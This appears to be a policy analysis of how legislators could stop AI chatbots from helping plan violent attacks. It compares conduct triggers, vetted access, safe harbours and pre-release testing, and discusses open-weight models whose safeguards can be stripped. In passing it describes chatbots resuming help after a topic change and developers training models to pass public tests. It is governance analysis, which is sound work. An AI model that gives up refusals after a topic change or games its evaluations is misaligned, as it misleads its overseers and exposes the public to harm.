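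Some legislators have tried to make such triggers more exact. A California bill on companion chatbots would require a warning and a referral to a crisis line after a user credibly states an intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop until a human moderator had reviewed the case, according to a California Assembly analysis. An inspector could easily check compliance with this rule, but someone who made one threat every four days would never trigger the pause.

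Florida's attorney general proposes penalising AI companies after a crime has occurred, with criminal sanctions that could include suspending a company's activity in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. His office announced the plan without releasing the full legislative language, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Until that language is released, a developer can't know whether answering a gunman's questions would count as taking part in the crime.

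Rules about what a chatbot may say could also face constitutional challenges in the United States. Hawaii's attorney general's office warned legislators that a bill banning certain chatbot statements might be open to a First Amendment challenge as a content-based law, according to Aloha State Daily's *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (2026). Requiring human review of a conversation after a threat might be easier to defend than a list of forbidden answers.

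### Vetted access and safe harbours

Vetted access would let professionals get answers that a developer withholds from the public. When someone requested sensitive detail, the developer would have to verify the user's role, limit its answers to the user's work, and keep monitoring the account. A developer that did all this would have a legal safe harbour, meaning protection from liability if the user later misused the information.

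Developers already vet users for cybersecurity work, but they have a legal reason to be cautious about doing the same for counter-terrorism. Suppose a content moderator passes the checks, gets a detailed assessment of an extremist manual and later helps an attacker. The victims could sue the developer for providing the assessment, while a moderator who was refused one would rarely have a claim. A safe harbour from such lawsuits would make it less risky for developers to help legitimate users.

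The objection to a safe harbor is that companies would do the minimum needed for protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a regulatory blueprint that would impose liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor". The paper calls this liability provision the hardest part to pin down, because the blueprint states the principle but doesn't provide a workable standard.

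A narrow safe harbour could fit that principle. It could cover only harm caused by a vetted user who asked for information within the approved purpose, and end once the developer received a serious warning about that person. A regulator should set the minimum checks, because a company that wrote its own could protect itself with weak ones.

### No special category

Legislators could decide against any special duty for attack planning. Developers whose models exceed a set size or capability would have to publish how they manage severe risks in general, and victims of an attack could sue a developer for ordinary negligence if its careless conduct caused them harm.

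Publishing safety frameworks already has wide support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing them, and the Carnegie Endowment found that state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability after the dispute over California's SB 1047. In Illinois, *SB3261* would extend the idea to large chatbot providers by requiring them to publish and follow a public safety plan. It would also let members of the public report safety incidents to the attorney general. The Illinois General Assembly lists the bill's last action as a referral in February 2026.

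A House Democrat has released a draft proposal that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The main advantage of having no special category is that nobody has to define terrorism, so no official can stretch the definition. The main disadvantage is that a company could publish a plan that barely mentions attacks and have no further duties until somebody died. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (2026) argue that transparency will not be enough without binding federal standards. The letter is mainly about AI systems escaping human control, but its argument applies here too.

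### The designs applied to five cases

The designs differ on four dual-use requests: when a venue is busiest, why police stopped a past plot, whether the instructions in an extremist manual would work, and how a man could hide his preparations from his family. They also differ on a fifth case, a school shooter with no ideology.

An uplift threshold would have little effect on the question about the venue, since visitors can usually find the answer themselves. A casualty threshold might restrict the question because crowds gather at the venue. A conduct trigger would allow the question until the user revealed a violent purpose.

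The manual is the best case for measuring uplift, because an expert judgment on whether the instructions work could save an attacker weeks of failed attempts and might not be available elsewhere. The question about hiding preparations is the weakest case. It involves no special knowledge or number of victims, so only signs of intent can distinguish the man who lives with his family from the novelist.

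| Design | Effect on the four requests | Does it catch the school shooter? | Whom it wrongly burdens | Could a regulator check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism as a named risk | Developers test all four but decide themselves how to respond | Only if the tests include attackers with no cause | People who study extremism, if developers respond by refusing more | Yes, by repeating the tests |
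| Measured uplift | Mainly restricts the manual | Only if the model measurably improves planning with ordinary weapons | Specialists who need technical detail | Yes, but good trials are expensive |
| Potential casualties | May restrict the venue and the manual | Not at a threshold of 50; probably at a low one | Venue staff and chemists | Partly, since forecasts of deaths are guesses |
| Conduct | Restricts any of them after signs of intent | Yes, if he reveals his purpose | Novelists, and people with violent thoughts they won't act on | Partly, with scripted conversations and samples of real ones |
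| Vetted access | Helps the security manager and the moderator; the student and novelist seldom need it | No, because he needs no restricted detail | Independent researchers | Yes, by auditing approvals |
| Transparency and negligence | No specific rule | Not beforehand; victims can sue | Few users, but victims bear uncompensated losses | Yes for publication, less so for quality |

None of the designs reliably catches a shooter who hides his purpose and asks only ordinary questions. Thresholds low enough to catch him would also restrict a great many harmless users.

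The conduct trigger comes closest to what most people find wrong about a chatbot helping a killer, but it is harder to supervise than testing. To learn how a company treats threats, a regulator would have to read private conversations or run scripted ones from test accounts. Scripts protect users' privacy and let the regulator compare companies, though a company might learn to recognise them.

### How the designs could work together

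A legislature could impose strict duties to test models before release and a narrower duty over individual conversations afterwards. Testing can be broad because it affects no particular user, but the duty over conversations should depend on evidence about the user involved.

Before release, the developer would test whether the model helps users plan attacks, whatever their motive. It would score how readily the model helps separately from how much that help adds to an attacker's capability, and publish a summary. The tests should include long conversations in which the user gradually reveals a plan. After release, the chatbot's operator would have to stop helping a user who had shown violent intent and asked about a specific target and method. Professionals could get an exception through vetted access, and negligence law would cover failures that the specific rules missed.

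The test results could also determine how much the operator had to do later. If a model usually kept refusing after a threat, automated safeguards might be enough. If it often started helping again when the user changed the subject, the operator could have to pause the conversation until an employee reviewed it. The developer would have to share its results with product builders, who might otherwise not know about the weakness.

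American proposals have already divided the subject in roughly this way. The Great American AI Act draft covered model development and left state laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots largely unaffected, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The original FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving the models' deployment and use to the states. Under that arrangement, Congress could require the tests and a state could require chatbots to respond to threats. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws.

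Combining designs also creates problems. A broad safe harbour could cancel the negligence claims meant to cover the gaps, so legislators would have to specify which takes priority. Small companies might struggle with duties that a large developer could afford. A revenue-based exemption would help them, and the draft Great American AI Act applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million. But a small developer can still publish a capable model, so the exemption would suit paperwork better than basic safety tests.

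### Open-weight models, hosts and repositories

Because people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, a test of the original model's willingness shows only how it behaves until someone alters it.

Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before publishing a powerful model, and to disclose the result. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or no release, may be proportionate. He knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test.

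His proposal suggests that if a developer of these models can't show that the refusals will last, it should assume that an altered copy will answer everything, and base the release decision on uplift. The developer could still release a small model that would add little to a web search even without its safeguards, but might not be able to release one that would give expert help to a novice.

Hadley would extend duties to the companies between the developer and the user. Hosts that run models for customers could make proportionate checks on anyone using an altered model at large scale. Repositories, the websites that distribute model files, could record who uploads them, label models without safeguards, and act on notices about models advertised for violence. The argument for duties on hosts is strongest for the largest models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi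 K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is too big for an individual to run at home, so most people who want to use it need a host. A small model can run on a personal computer, where no host can intervene.

**Cost.** Hadley thinks a competent team could determine in a few weeks whether a frontier model's safeguards can be removed. That would be a modest expense for a large developer but a serious one for a university, and the result can go out of date when somebody finds a new method. If each review took an hour, Hugging Face would need about 17 full-time employees for a year to review the 29,000 repositories that Tech Against Terrorism found advertising unprotected models on its site, and people would keep uploading new ones.

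**Open research.** Researchers use open-weight models, which they sometimes alter, to study how safeguards fail. Fiction writers and security testers use altered models too. Hadley himself considers open models among the most valuable developments in the field, because they let organisations keep data private and let countries run capable systems under their own laws. A blanket ban on altered models would harm these users to stop a small number of attackers. Giving vetted researchers access to withheld weights would reduce the harm, but copies could leak.

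A country can regulate companies that host AI models on its territory, but a host elsewhere could offer an altered model to anyone with an account. American or European duties might also push developers to publish from countries with weaker rules. Governments could still act against foreign companies that have local customers or offices, and developers would gain less by moving if countries agreed on tests. These measures would not retrieve a model that people had already downloaded, so the decision before release matters more than any later enforcement.

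### Who would set and update the standard

The standard has to change as models and attackers change, but a legislature may take years to amend a statute. One option is for the statute to define the harms and duties, while an expert body writes and updates the tests.

Heath wants dedicated terrorism units in public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the US government's centre for AI standards and testing (CAISI). He also proposes a shared channel through which companies and governments would collect, verify and circulate intelligence about terrorists' use of AI. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert quoted in the Washington Examiner article, has proposed a similar "fusion center" because no single organisation sees all the evidence. Such a centre could tell testers what attackers are trying.

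The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a rule requiring government assessment before release will work only as well as CAISI can carry it out. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster than building a private industry of assessors, and more independent. Hashim and colleagues report that, of the three main federal bills, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations.

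Supporters of private verifiers think these verifiers would adapt faster than officials. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

Outcomes are a poor way to judge a verifier of terrorism safeguards, however, because serious attacks are rare. Suppose careful verification leaves a 2% chance each year that a model contributes to a major attack, and lax verification leaves a 6% chance. The lax verifier would still have a 73% chance of a clean record after five years:

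*0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73*

Developers might prefer a verifier that was cheaper or easier to satisfy. A regulator would have to check the verifiers' work directly, for example by giving them models with known weaknesses and seeing whether they find them, and stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

A working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, developed best practices and standards for AI safety products related to terrorist exploitation, according to GIFCT (2025). GIFCT's members have experience that is useful for writing tests, but they would also have to pass those tests, so a public body should make the final decision. That body could publish its methods but keep some questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass a fully public test without making them safer in other situations.

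### Keeping the category from covering dissent

A category created for people planning massacres could later cover protesters, separatists or critics of a government. Heath mentions that Sri Lanka and Russia have restricted access to major technology platforms over alleged misinformation about terrorist attacks or support for extremism. A developer that has built tools to detect "extremism" could face demands to use them in the same way.

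The best protection is to define the category by planned violence, without reference to ideology or governments' lists of banned groups. If damage to infrastructure counted only when it endangered life, organising an illegal protest or damaging an empty building would fall outside the definition. Propaganda and recruitment would not fall under the stricter legal duty, but developers could still address them through their usage policies.

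The statute could let the expert body change the tests but allow only the legislature to extend the duty to new harms. The duty could also expire after, say, five years unless legislators renewed it. Heath wants permanent funding for the units that do the testing, but the powers could still have an expiry date. Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation offers a model for outside scrutiny, provided the reviewer could see refused requests and police referrals as well as the company's published totals.

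Auditors could test a chatbot for political bias by sending it 1,000 pairs of harmless questions that were identical except for the cause the user supported. If it refused 40 questions from supporters of one cause and 120 from supporters of the other, the company would have to explain the difference. This would detect a biased filter even if the written definition looked neutral.

Brobst wants developers to work with police and intelligence agencies to identify accounts used for illicit activity, even when the conversations don't immediately break the companies' rules. This might uncover a plot, but it could also let an agency ask a company to monitor people because of their associations. To limit this risk, the statute could require specific evidence of planned violence before a company shared a user's conversations, and court approval when the authorities asked for them, with an exception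 for emergencies.

These limits would be hardest to keep after an attack. Brobst himself warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to mandatory data collection and surveillance. Legislators could prepare by requiring any emergency extension of the category to expire within months, before officials and companies come to treat it as normal.
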